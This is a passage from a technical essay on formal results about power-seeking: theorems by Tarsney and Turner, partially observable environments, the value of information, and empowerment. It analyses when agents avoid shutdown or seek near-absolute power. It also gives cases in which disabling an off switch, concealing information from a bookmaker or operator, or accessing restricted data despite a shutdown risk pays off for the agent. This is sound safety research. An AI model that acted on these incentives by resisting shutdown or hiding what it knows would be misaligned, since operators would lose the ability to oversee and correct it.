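A different extra option would produce a strict tendency. Suppose lottery B instead gave o1, o2 and o3 probabilities of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2. Some agents that prefer o1 to o2 would now go down because they like o3 even more. With independent uniform utilities, the agent would go down three quarters of the time. Tarsney guarantees a strict tendency in general with a fourth relation, permuted interiority, which requires the relabelled smaller set to lie inside the larger one with room on all sides. The proof relies on the earlier result about relabelling, so it also needs pairwise swaps.

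### Why no definition of power ranks everything

All four relations leave many pairs of positions unranked. Tarsney considers filling the gaps with a numerical measure, such as the highest probability the agent can give to an event, averaged over all events. Any such measure would rank every pair, but Tarsney proves that no complete ranking can be even weakly convergent.

The proof uses two positions that suit different kinds of agent. With four outcomes, the first position lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it give one outcome of its choice a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

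| Utilities of the four outcomes | Value of the veto | Value of the promotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is satisfied with all but one outcome prefers to veto that outcome, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome prefers to make that one more likely. Rearranging the utilities makes no difference in either row, because the agent can choose which outcome to veto or promote. If the distribution of goals is concentrated near the top row, the agent will therefore almost certainly prefer the veto, and if it is concentrated near the bottom row, the agent will almost certainly prefer the promotion. Both distributions can meet all three conditions for random goals, so any ranking that puts one position above the other will contradict one of them.

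Assigning the two positions equal values does not help, because weak convergence would then require a random agent to choose each of them half the time under every distribution. The averaging measure gives both positions 31/48. POWER with uniform rewards gives both 0.6, and an agent with independent uniform utilities does choose each half the time. But the tie depends on the uniform distribution and disappears when high or low utilities become more common.

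The last section's choice between a sure outcome and two gambles showed that different orbits can rank a particular pair of actions differently. The new result shows that a better definition of power cannot settle such cases. Tarsney concludes that any definition based on the options alone must either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. Dropping the MDP removes many assumptions about the environment, but we still need to know something about the agent's goals.

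### When near-absolute power is within reach

These gaps matter less if one option gives the agent nearly complete control. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can also randomise, so it has every possible lottery available, including all those available from any other position. This holds without relabelling or symmetry. Both the agent that wants a veto and the agent that wants a promotion would therefore choose absolute power if they could get it without giving anything up.

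Real agents will not have absolute power, but expected utility changes smoothly as the available probabilities change. If an agent can bring about any outcome it likes with a probability of at least 99%, then whatever its goal, no other position can be better for it by more than 0.01 on a utility scale from 0 to 1.

Tarsney predicts power-seeking only when the agent's other prospects are not already very good and the downsides of seeking power are not very large. Suppose the agent's best outcome is worth 1, its worst is worth 0, and a failed bid for near-absolute power leads to the worst outcome. An agent that expects 0.5 without making the bid gains by trying if the chance of failure is below about 49%. An agent that expects 0.95 gains only if that chance is below about 4%, and one that expects more than 0.99 may have no reason to try.

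The argument therefore applies best to a future in which a single system has a good chance of gaining control over almost everything. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, even the strongest can't bring about whatever they choose. Seeking power in such a world is also risky and rules out some attractive lives, such as a quiet, private one. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may then be of little use for predicting what agents will do.

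How close an agent can come to absolute power also depends on how finely we distinguish outcomes. A ruler might be able to decide which of three laws a country adopts, but not where every citizen will be standing a year later. If the agent's goal depends only on the laws, only its power over them matters, and that power may be nearly absolute. But if any difference in detail makes a separate outcome, nobody can bring about a chosen outcome with near certainty. Tarsney concedes that absolute power may be impossible when outcomes are distinguished finely enough.

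Absolute power in this sense also doesn't have to reduce anyone else's power. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends is ordering a pizza, and each would go along with any topping another suggested. Each could bring about any order with certainty, so they all have absolute power over the pizza at once. An agent would have a reason to take power away from others only if they wanted something different and were unwilling to defer. The decision tree can represent this only by fixing in advance how they respond.

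## Environments the agent cannot fully observe

A plan that responds only to observations still produces a lottery over outcomes, so the lottery argument applies in principle even when some states are hidden. But an agent that sees only part of its environment can produce fewer lotteries than one that sees everything. Whether most goals still favour keeping options open depends on which lotteries the agent can still produce.

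### Beliefs in place of states

The standard model is the partially observable MDP, or POMDP. It adds to an MDP a set of observations and a rule that gives the probability of each observation for each state and latest action. The agent receives the observations but never sees the state, so it has to rely on a belief state, its probability distribution over hidden states given its past actions and observations.

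In a textbook example from MIT's *Partially observable MDPs* (2026), a tiger waits behind one of two doors, and the agent starts with a belief of 0.5 for each door. Opening a door is worth 10 if the agent escapes and −100 if it meets the tiger. The agent can also pay 1 to listen, which points to the correct door 85% of the time. After an action a and an observation o, the agent updates its belief b with Bayes' rule:

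new b(s′) = P(o | s′, a) × Σ P(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum over all states s gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The tiger stays where it is while the agent listens, so the sum leaves the old belief unchanged. If the agent hears a roar from the left, the left door gets 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 and the right door gets 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. Dividing both by their total of 0.5 gives 0.85 and 0.15. After a second roar from the left, the figures before division are 0.7225 and 0.0225, so the belief that the tiger is on the left rises to about 0.97. If the second roar had come from the right, that belief would have returned to 0.5. Opening the right door is worth −6.5 at a belief of 0.85 and about 6.7 at 0.97.

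The belief contains everything from the past that matters for future decisions, so a policy can choose actions based on the belief alone. This turns the POMDP into an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward at a belief is the average of the hidden states' rewards, weighted by how probable each state is, and the observation probabilities determine the transition probabilities between beliefs. For example, listening at a belief of 0.85 leads to a belief of 0.97 with probability 0.745 and to 0.5 with probability 0.255.

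Converting a POMDP to a belief MDP preserves the best value the agent can achieve. Kori and Watanabe (2026) prove this for a broad class of systems in *From Coalgebraic Determinization to Belief Construction for Partial Observability*, and illustrate it with a small POMDP. The agent's first move earns 1 and leads with equal probability to one of two states that look the same. Action a then earns 1 in the first state only, and action b earns 2 in the second state only. If the agent could see the state, it would expect 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 2 = 2.5. Because it can't, it must choose the same action in both states, and the best choice is b, for an expected total of 2, which is also the best value in the belief MDP.

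### Why the belief MDP is not enough

A belief MDP is an MDP, but one obstacle to applying Turner and colleagues' theorems to it directly is that they assume finitely many states. Even the tiger problem has infinitely many beliefs, because each further roar from the left brings the agent's belief that the tiger is there closer to 1 without reaching it. A time limit removes this obstacle, since an agent that starts from a given belief can reach only finitely many others in a fixed number of steps.

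A time limit does not solve the problem with goals. The theorems rely on rearranging rewards freely among states, which here are beliefs, but the rewards of the hidden states determine the reward of every belief. If an agent gets 0 wherever the tiger is, then a belief that both locations are equally likely must also be worth 0. A free rearrangement could make that belief worth 1 and both certain beliefs worth 0, so that the agent wants to stay unsure where the tiger is. No reward function over hidden states can express that goal.

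Including such goals can reverse which action is better more often. In the earlier choice between a sure outcome and two gambles, action A leads to outcome x, while action B lets the agent choose an even gamble between y1 and y2 or between y2 and y3. If the agent never sees how a gamble turns out, it has three possible final beliefs, one after A and two after B. When each belief has its own reward, treating the beliefs as ordinary states under average reward makes B at least as good as A in at least two thirds of every orbit. When the rewards belong to the four hidden outcomes instead, A is better in 14 of the 24 ways to assign the values 1, 0.96, 0.9 and 0 to those outcomes.

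### Counting visits to hidden states

The proof can be repaired by leaving the rewards with the hidden states and using beliefs only to choose actions. If the agent acts for a fixed number of steps, a deterministic plan specifies a first action and then an action for each possible sequence of observations. With three actions and two observations, a three-step plan has 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 decision points, so there are 3^7 = 2,187 plans. For ten steps there are about 10^488 plans, which is too many to list but still finite.

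For each plan π, let f_π(s) be the expected number of discounted visits to hidden state s:

f_π(s) = Σ γ^t × P(the state at step t is s, under π)

The sum runs over the time steps t. The agent may never learn which states it visited, but the plan, the starting belief and the environment determine these probabilities. At each step, the expected reward is the sum over states of each state's probability multiplied by its reward. Adding up the steps gives

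value of π = Σ f_π(s) × R(s)

where the sum now runs over the hidden states. MIT's *From HMMs to POMDPs to Bandits* writes the value this way for an agent that observes nothing. Observations make the plan branch, but averaging over the branches gives the same formula, because the reward at each step still depends only on the hidden state.

The value again has the form used in the swap argument, with one entry for each hidden state. Let A be the set of visit vectors for plans that begin with one action, and B the set for plans that begin with another. If B contains a copy of every non-dominated vector in A, the earlier chain of inequalities holds, so at least as many versions of any reward function favour B as favour A. The copies can also come from mixtures of plans, as with other uncertain outcomes.

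Without a time limit there are infinitely many plans, but a best plan still exists when rewards are discounted. *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) restates a theorem that, with finitely many hidden states and actions, some fixed rule for choosing actions from beliefs achieves the best value from every belief. The chain of inequalities still holds because it compares only best values. The orbits also remain finite because there are only finitely many hidden states to rearrange.

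Finding an optimal plan in a POMDP is much harder than knowing that one exists. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh list the classic results that planning is PSPACE-complete with a fixed horizon and undecidable with an infinite one. The first means that planning is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and the second means that no algorithm can solve every case. Assuming that an agent acts optimally is therefore much less realistic in a POMDP than in a small MDP.

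However, the swap argument also works when the agent can choose only from a limited set of plans, provided that the set contains the right copies and the agent picks the best plan in it. For example, an agent without memory can respond only to its latest observation. With three actions and two possible observations, it has nine deterministic rules to choose from, however long it acts.

### Symmetry has to include the senses

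A symmetrical layout is enough to supply the copies in a fully observed environment, but in a POMDP the agent must also be able to carry out the copied plan using the observations it gets. It always can if swapping the hidden states, and relabelling actions and observations where necessary, leaves the starting belief and all the probabilities unchanged.

Suppose two aisles in a warehouse each end at a junction with two storage bays. Every morning, a random shuffle decides which turn leads to which bay, and a sign at each junction shows the result. The agent stays in the bay it reaches, and only its long-run reward counts. If both signs are lit, each aisle contains a copy of the other, and the two tie in every orbit. This holds even if one sign is red and the other blue, because the agent can read either.

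If the light fails in the left aisle, the agent reaches each bay there with probability 1/2 whichever way it turns, but it can still choose its bay in the right aisle. It can match the left-hand lottery by tossing a coin between the two right-hand bays, so the right aisle contains a copy of the left, but the reverse is no longer true. If two of the four bays have a reward of 1 and the other two have 0, going right is better in five of the six versions and going left in one. With independent uniform rewards, going right is better with probability 17/24, or about 71%. The agent's limited view therefore creates a tendency toward the right aisle that the layout alone does not produce.

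Shutdown can meet the condition however little the agent observes. Suppose a robot doesn't know which of ten rooms it is in, and each hidden state records the room and whether the robot is on. Shutdown leaves the robot off in its current room, while idling leaves it on in the same room. Its uncertainty about the room affects both options equally, so swapping "on" with "off" for each room turns the long-run visits for shutdown into those for idling, whatever the robot's belief. This assumes that nobody reacts differently to an idle robot than to one that is shut down.

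This again depends on the choice of states. If the model has a single off state for all ten rooms, shutdown is a sure outcome and idling is a lottery over the rooms. In that case, the same argument applies only if the robot can reach a particular room with certainty.

### A nine-state example

A set of unsigned public notes applies the theory to a POMDP with nine states in which the agent observes nothing. The notes rely on theorem A.13 from an unpublished draft by Turner. Turner and Tadepalli include a theorem with the same number and subject, and it is probably the published version.

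From the start state, the agent can go left to state s1 or right to state s2. At s1, one action leads by chance to x1 or y1, and the other to x2 or y2. At s2, both actions lead by chance to x3 or y3. Suppose that in each pair, the x state has probability 60% and the y state 40%. All six x and y states are terminal.

Since the agent sees nothing, a plan is a sequence of actions, and only three plans differ in their effects. With γ = 0.9 and no time limit, each plan visits the start once and has the following discounted visits to other states.

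| Plan | Middle state | Final states |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then left | s1: 0.9 | x1: 4.86, y1: 3.24 |
| Left, then right | s1: 0.9 | x2: 4.86, y2: 3.24 |
| Right, then either | s2: 0.9 | x3: 4.86, y3: 3.24 |

Swapping s2 with s1, x3 with x1 and y3 with y1 turns the third row into the first. By the swap argument, at least as many versions of any reward function favour going left as going right, at every discount rate.

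Theorem A.13 does not establish a ratio of at least two to one here, even though two plans begin by going left. The theorem can supply such ratios for many decision rules besides choosing the best option, but it requires each swap to leave the agent's whole set of options unchanged. This swap changes that set because it turns the second row into a plan that passes through s2 and ends in x2 or y2, which is impossible in this environment.

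The ratio itself also fails. If one state has a reward of 1 and the other eight have 0, there are nine versions. Going left is better in five of them, where the reward is in s1, x1, y1, x2 or y2. Going right is better in three, where the reward is in s2, x3 or y3, and the two tie when it is in the start state. The ratio is therefore five to three.

Under average reward, the middle states do not matter, so the swap only has to exchange x3 with x1 and y3 with y1. This leaves the set of options unchanged. A similar swap works for x2 and y2, so theorem A.13 applies, and going left wins by at least two to one in every orbit. Of the nine versions above, going left now wins four, loses two and ties three.

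Hiding the state makes no difference in this example. The agent's last meaningful choice is at s1, and it knows when it is there because the first move is certain. An agent that could observe the full state would have the same three options. The example illustrates the method, but it doesn't test what happens when the agent lacks information it needs.

### Options the agent cannot tell how to reach

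The dark junction provides such a test. Suppose the agent can either shut down or go to a junction where a random shuffle decides which turn leads to bay 1 and which to bay 2. Shutdown is a single terminal state, and the agent maximises average reward. If the sign is lit, the agent can settle in whichever bay it prefers. If the sign is dark, each bay is still one turn away, but the agent can't tell which turn to take.

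| Rewards of the three final states | Sign | Versions favouring the junction | Versions favouring shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | Lit | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 0 | Dark | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Lit | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1, 0 | Dark | 1 | 2 | 0 |

With the sign lit, shutdown is the better choice in at most a third of any orbit. With the sign dark, one orbit in the table favours the junction and the other favours shutdown, so neither action is better for most reward functions. For independent uniform rewards, the probability that the junction is better falls from 2/3 with the sign lit to 1/2 with it dark. In the limit as γ approaches 1, the POWER of the position just after choosing the junction also falls from 2/3 to 1/2, if we average the best value available to an agent with that belief, and 1/2 is no more than the POWER of being shut down.

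A partly legible sign gives results in between. If the agent reads it correctly with probability q, the junction is better with probability (1 + q)/3 under uniform rewards, which is about 62% at 85% accuracy and about 66% at 97%. The exact theorem still fails at any accuracy below 100%, because shutdown is better in two of the three versions with rewards 1, 1 and 0. At 85% accuracy, however, shutdown is better by only 0.15. The near-symmetry version of the swap argument has a margin of 0.3 here, so it does not cover these two versions. Any goal that favours shutdown by more than 0.3 still has a partner that favours the junction.

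These results apply to an agent that takes its own ignorance into account. Because exact planning is hard, many systems use approximations, which can bring back the tendency to avoid shutdown. QMDP, an approximation that MIT describes, plans as if the hidden state will become visible at the next step. A QMDP planner therefore expects to be able to choose its bay, so it goes to the junction whenever either bay is worth more than shutdown. With uniform rewards, this happens for two thirds of goals. The sign at the junction is dark, however, so the planner has to guess. It avoids shutdown as often as an agent with perfect sight, but for one goal in six it does so even though shutting down has the higher expected reward.

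The example also assumes that the agent's rewards do not reveal the state. Many reinforcement-learning agents receive their reward at each step and can learn from it. If the junction's two hidden arrangements have different rewards, such an agent can tell them apart on arrival and choose the right turn without the sign. Independent uniform rewards differ with probability 1, so the junction would again be better for two thirds of goals. The derivation from visits to hidden states does not directly cover this case, because it assumes the agent gets the same observations whatever its goal. In a POMDP where rewards are also observations, the available plans depend on the reward function.

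### Reversible dynamics

Reversible physics, in which no two states ever merge, can remove the tendency to avoid shutdown, just as the log of past actions can. Turner accepts this for an agent that sees the full state, but says reversibility is not enough to remove the tendency when the agent sees only part of the state.

The two-by-two screen shows why. After the agent flips pixel 1, its next three moves leave the screen unchanged, but suppose each possible move shifts the dust behind the screen differently. The 64 possible sequences of moves then produce 64 histories of the whole world but only one history of the screen. Flipping pixel 2 leads to 64 histories of either kind. The two choices therefore lead to equal numbers of histories if goals assign a separate value to each history of the whole world. If goals depend on what the agent sees, the count is 1 against 64, and flipping pixel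 2 is optimal for almost all goals in every orbit.

Turner's remark therefore holds only if the agent's goals concern observations. If they concern the hidden world, covering the dust does not break the tie. The dynamics are deterministic and the agent knows the starting state, so it can work out where the dust is without looking and can still bring about any of the 64 hidden histories.

Reversibility can prevent an agent that does not know its starting state from making any single outcome certain. In a reversible world, each action only moves the probabilities from one state to another, so an agent that starts with an even belief over two states and observes nothing will always have an even belief over two states. Irreversible actions can sometimes remove this uncertainty. For example, a robot that has lost its position in a corridor can keep driving left until it must be at the wall, because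 driving into the wall merges all its possible positions.

### Published results

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a power-seeking theorem for POMDPs. Thorstad's list of follow-up theorems includes none, and Tarsney works with decision trees and utilities over final outcomes. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the settings where researchers have proved or measured power-seeking: optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions, learned goals under assumptions about training, and small grid worlds.

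The closest published work is Turner and Tadepalli's analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, which distinguishes the game's states from the screens the player sees. Rewards depend on the screen at step 1,000. The player can reach far more screens by leaving the first room, because it can then collect different items and enter other rooms. If n times as many screens require leaving as don't, an agent that picks the best available screen leaves the room under at least n versions of a reward function for every one under which it stays. But the game is deterministic, so an agent that knows the game can reach any of these screens with a fixed sequence of moves and never has to infer a hidden state.

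For random environments, Turner and Tadepalli write only that the agent would choose among probability distributions over final screens and that the analysis "would proceed similarly". This leaves out the problem shown by the dark junction, that a large number of possible screens does not guarantee a copy if the agent can't control which one it gets. They also acknowledge that they do not see how to apply their counting theorem to POMDPs with infinitely many states.

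Other theorems about agents do extend to hidden states. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) shows that agents able to achieve a wide range of goals must contain a model of their environment, even when they act only on observations. For power-seeking, the finite case needs little new mathematics, since the value formula and the swap argument are both simple. It is harder to describe which POMDPs have the required symmetry, because that depends on what the agent can find out as well as on how the environment is laid out.

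Hidden information can also give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, and showing this doesn't require counting how many goals favor avoiding it. In one version of the off-switch game, an AI assistant and a human want the same outcome but see different parts of the state. The assistant can disable its off switch and act, turn itself off, or wait and let the human decide. Disabling the switch is sometimes the assistant's best option, even though the human is rational, because the human may lack information that the assistant has. If the human knows everything the assistant knows, this incentive disappears, because always letting the human decide is then optimal.

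## Gathering information as a way of gaining power

At the junction with the dark sign, lighting the sign raised the agent's POWER from 1/2 to 2/3, although the bays and the routes to them stayed the same. If the agent could light the sign itself, any goal that ranks one bay above the other would give it a reason to do so. Learning about a hidden state lets an agent bring about more, and the proof does not require the environment to be symmetric.

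### A guess between two boxes

A prize is equally likely to be in the left box or the right box, and the agent has one guess. If it guesses left with probability p, it wins with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, so every strategy gives it the same lottery over winning and losing.

Now suppose a light first points to one of the boxes and is right 80% of the time. An agent that follows the light with probability q, and otherwise goes against it, wins with probability 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q. By choosing q, it can set its chance of winning anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. Nothing outside that range is possible, because every strategy is a mixture of following the light (0.8), going against it (0.2) and ignoring it (0.5).

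An agent that wants to lose gains as much as one that wants to win, because each can now get the outcome it wants 80% of the time. Any agent that prefers one outcome to the other benefits.

This changes if goals can also depend on where the prize was and which box the agent chose. There are then four outcomes, and the light helps only if it might change which box the agent opens. An agent that wants to open the left box wherever the prize is doesn't need the light. The table shows POWER, the average value of the agent's best strategy, for independent uniform utilities.

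| What goals depend on | No light | 80% light | Perfect light | Goals that gain from the 80% light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning or losing | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 100% |
| The prize's location and the guess | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 34% |

Even a perfect light helps with only half of the goals in the second row, because for the other half the same box is best wherever the prize is.

### Why free information never lowers expected utility

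I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an agent maximising expected utility never does worse, in expectation, by getting free information before it decides. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces earlier versions to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. The proof compares two quantities, where e stands for a possible finding and a for an act:

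deciding now = max over a of Σ P(e) × EU(a | e)

deciding after learning = Σ P(e) × max over a of EU(a | e)

Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the formulas differ only in the order of summing and maximising. In the first, the agent must pick one act for all findings, while in the second, it can pick the best act for each. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that can choose the best tax regime for each US state, which raises total income at least as much as one that must apply a single regime everywhere. The second formula gives a strictly higher value whenever the finding has some chance of changing the decision.

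*Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity* (2026) proves the same result for an agent that chooses actions over time using selected parts of its history. Giving the agent more of its history never lowers the expected value of its best action.

Good's theorem compares expected utilities for one goal at a time, while Tarsney compares the sets of lotteries available with and without the information. The agent has the same actions after learning something as before. Each action's lottery may now depend on what the agent learned, but averaged over all possible findings, it equals the original lottery. The agent can therefore reproduce any old lottery by ignoring what it learns, so free information can add lotteries to the set but never remove any. If the set grows, then by Tarsney's result on inclusion, a randomly chosen agent is more likely than not to choose the information.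 The same reasoning works in a POMDP, where every plan that ignores a new observation remains available.

An agent seeks information only if its plans account for what it will learn later. Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, measures the value of information by comparing the best policy with a naive one that plans as if it will never update its beliefs. Suppose that switching on the light takes one step and γ = 0.9. The naive planner sees switching on the light as only a delay, so it guesses at once, for an expected value of 0.5. The best policy switches on the light first, for an expected value of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A QMDP planner sees no advantage in switching on the light over waiting, because it expects to see the hidden state at the next step anyway.

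Some agent designs directly reward gathering information. Active inference, a framework from neuroscience, gives agents a bonus for actions that they expect to change their beliefs, and Wei shows that this can bring a naive planner closer to the best policy. But an agent with such a bonus may also collect information that no decision depends on. That behavior would come from its design and not be evidence that information is useful for most goals.

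### When one signal is better than another

Blackwell (1951) asked in *Comparison of Experiments* when one source of information, or signal, is better than another for every purpose. An agent's signal and decision rule determine its expected loss in each hidden state. One signal is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, it lets the agent achieve every list of expected losses across the hidden states that the other signal does.

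*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives two equivalent conditions for one signal to be less informative than another. The first is that the less informative signal is a garbled version of the other, meaning that someone could produce it by adding noise to the other. The second is that every agent that updates by Bayes' rule values the more informative signal at least as much, whatever the agent's prior beliefs and losses. Blackwell proved in 1951 that garbling is equivalent to being less informative, but only when there are two hidden states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof of a more general result and extended it to signals with infinitely many possible readings.

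For example, reversing the 80% light's report one time in six turns it into a 70% light, so the 80% light is more informative. But many pairs of signals have no ranking. An alarm that always rings when the prize is on the left, and rings half the time when it is on the right, can't be ranked against the 80% light.

| Goal | With the 80% light | With the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Win the prize (chance of success) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
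| Avoid missing a prize on the left (expected loss) | 0.50 | 0.25 |

In the second row, an agent loses 100 if it guesses right when the prize is on the left, and 1 if it guesses left when the prize is on the right. The light is too unreliable to risk guessing right, so an agent relying on it always guesses left. The alarm is silent only when the prize is on the right, so an agent that hears nothing can safely guess right.

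Tarsney's veto and promotion could not be ranked for the same reason. Describing outcomes more coarsely can again hide the problem. If goals depend only on winning or losing, the alarm allows any chance of winning from 0.25 to 0.75. The light allows any chance from 0.2 to 0.8, which includes that whole range, so it gives more power.

### How the premises can fail

Good's theorem requires the information to be free. Ahmed and Salow note that this rules out spending time or money, or giving up other opportunities, to get it. Suppose that using the light lowers the agent's utility by 0.1. The light is worth 0.3 times the difference between the agent's utilities for winning and losing, so using it is worthwhile only for goals with a difference above 1/3. If utilities are uniformly distributed, that is 44% of goals, down from all of them when the light was free. Tarsney concedes that information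 is almost never free, but regards the free case as a useful idealisation.

The agent must also update its beliefs correctly and know that it will. Suppose that a correct guess scores 1, a wrong guess scores −10, and the agent may decline to guess and score 0. An agent that knows the light is 80% reliable declines, because following it would score 0.8 − 2 = −1.2 on average. An agent that treats the light as infallible guesses and loses 1.2 on average, whereas it would have declined without the light. Skyrms gives the example of a prisoner who has good reason not to look, because they expect a "mindworm" to make them believe the opposite of whatever they observe.

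Ahmed and Salow describe a subtler failure. An unmarked clock has one hand, which is equally likely to point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. An agent that glances at the clock learns the direction only to within one place on either side. The agent can bet that the number is odd or that it is even. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it wins. Without looking, the agent would lose 10 cents on average on either bet, so it buys neither. If the hand is at 53 and the agent looks, it knows only that the number is 52, 53 or 54. Two of the three are even, so it bets on even and loses. The agent picks the losing bet in the same way wherever the hand points, so it always loses 60 cents by looking.

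The example works only if the agent can't tell exactly what evidence it got from its glance. If it knew that its evidence was "52, 53 or 54", it could infer that the hand was at 53. Philosophers dispute whether an agent can be unsure of its own evidence in this way. The POMDP model rules this out, because each observation is a distinct symbol that the agent always recognises.

The theorem fails in a more practical way when other people react to the agent's learning. A bookmaker might charge 0.4 for a guess that pays 1 if correct. Without the light, the guess is worth 0.1 after the price. If the bookmaker sees the agent consult the light and withdraws the offer, the agent gets nothing. If the agent can look unseen, the guess is worth 0.4, so it also has a reason to conceal what it knows. Similarly, suppose an operator who notices an agent looking at restricted data shuts it down with probability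 x, and shutdown is worth 0 to the agent. If the data raise its chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8, looking is worthwhile only when 0.8(1 − x) is more than 0.5, so x must be below 37.5%.

*Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) attributes such failures in games to a violation of the assumption that the agent's acts do not change the probabilities of the states. Looking can violate this assumption even when no one else is involved. Skyrms recalls a film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. Tarsney's framework can represent these effects as chance events that follow the decision to look. But then the lotteries available after looking no longer include all those available without looking, so the proof does not apply.

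Someone can also react in advance, by predicting what the agent will do. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. Evidential decision theory evaluates an act by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had chosen it. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, taking only the closed box is worth $900,000 on this theory. An agent that looks inside the closed box first will take both boxes whatever it sees, so looking first is worth only $101,000 beforehand. Skyrms concludes that a follower of evidential decision theory would refuse to look, even for free. Here Good's theorem fails because of how the agent evaluates its acts.

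### Information for every goal and information for one

Free information never hurts an agent that meets the premises, but it may be useful for only a few decisions. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information relative to a decision problem, so the same fact can be valuable in one problem and worthless in another.

Suppose an agent can enter one of ten rooms and has an independent utility for each. It knows what is in each room, but someone may have swapped the numbers on each neighbouring pair of doors, so each door is equally likely to lead to either of two rooms. Learning whether the numbers are swapped lets the agent enter its favourite room with certainty. This makes it better off whatever its goal, unless it values some rooms equally.

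Now suppose that the numbers are correct and the agent knows the contents of nine rooms, but the tenth contains either x or y with equal probability. Learning which one it contains helps only if the agent would choose the tenth room for one of them and a different room for the other. If utilities are independent and identically distributed, this is true of 9/55 of goals, or about 16%. With 99 known rooms instead of nine, the share falls to about 2%.

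Information about the door numbers is convergent in Bostrom's sense of being useful for a wide range of goals, but information about the tenth room is not. Both meet Tarsney's definition of strict convergence, because a random agent tosses a coin when it is indifferent. With 99 known rooms, that agent would choose to look inside the uncertain one about 51% of the time. If looking took any effort, it would do so at most 2% of the time.

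The door numbers matter for nearly every goal because they determine what the agent's actions do. Information about one outcome matters mainly for goals under which that outcome ranks near the top. An agent with many tasks has more uses for this kind of information. If it faces two separate problems whose payoffs add, the total value of knowing a fact is the sum of its values in the two problems, neither of which is negative.

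### Comparing POWER with empowerment

Klyubin and colleagues introduced empowerment, a measure of control that predates POWER, in 2005. They defined it as the greatest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes some number of steps later. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the observation. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different observations the agent can bring about, so an agent that can bring about two has 1 bit of empowerment, and an agent that can bring about four has 2 bits.

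Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and give an example in which the result depends on whether that number is even or odd. This also happens in a simple environment with a hub and three rooms, where the agent can enter any room from the hub but must return to the hub on the next step. Its empowerment at the hub is 1.58 bits for an odd number of steps and 0 for an even number. POWER does not have this problem. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, POWER at the hub approaches 0.625 as γ approaches 1, because the agent spends half its time at the hub, where the reward averages 0.5, and half in the room with the highest reward, which averages 0.75.

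Their other example compares two positions that have the same empowerment at every horizon, although one gives more control over the route. In a small version, the agent passes through one of two middle states and ends in one of two final states. In one environment, the choice of middle state fixes the final state, while in the other the agent can choose each separately. Empowerment is 1 bit in both, whether measured after one step or two. But if the middle and final rewards count equally, the agent's average best value is 0.62 per step in the first environment and 0.67 in the second, the same as for the four-outcome guess without a light and with a perfect one. In both comparisons, the agent does better when it can make two choices separately, one for each step or one for each hidden state.

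Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment could be adjusted to handle such cases, perhaps by considering whole trajectories. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar definition. It builds on work by Capdepuy that measures the influence of actions on the whole sequence of observations and lets the agent respond to what it sees. By that measure, the agent has 1 bit of empowerment in the environment with one real choice and 2 bits in the environment with two.

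When sensors are noisy, a difference remains even after this adjustment. Suppose a switch reliably opens or closes a valve, and a sensor then reports the valve's position. In the table, goals concern either the valve's true position or whether the agent's guess wins, with uniform rewards. The agent sees the result of its guess.

| Situation | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Switch with a perfect sensor | 0.67 | 1 bit |
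| Switch with an 80% sensor | 0.67 | 0.28 bits |
| Switch with a dead sensor | 0.67 | 0 bits |
| Guess without the light | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Guess with the 80% light | 0.60 | 0.28 bits |

The agent controls the valve equally well in the first three rows, but empowerment falls because the agent sees less of its own effect. Empowerment is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent with failing sensors could affect the world. If goals concerned the sensor's reading rather than the valve, POWER would fall too, from 0.67 to 0.60 and then 0.50.

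In the last two rows, both measures rise when the agent gets the light. The rise in empowerment depends on its later definition. The original definition considers only sequences of actions fixed in advance, which cannot respond to the light, so empowerment stays at zero.

### Can an agent be both responsive and powerful?

Abel and colleagues also define plasticity, which measures how much an agent's observations influence its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that the agent's plasticity and empowerment cannot both be at their maximum over the same period. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the lever does nothing and the light changes at random, so the mouse has the most to learn. The mouse has the most influence in the room at the other end, where the lever controls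 the light completely, but it has nothing new to learn there.

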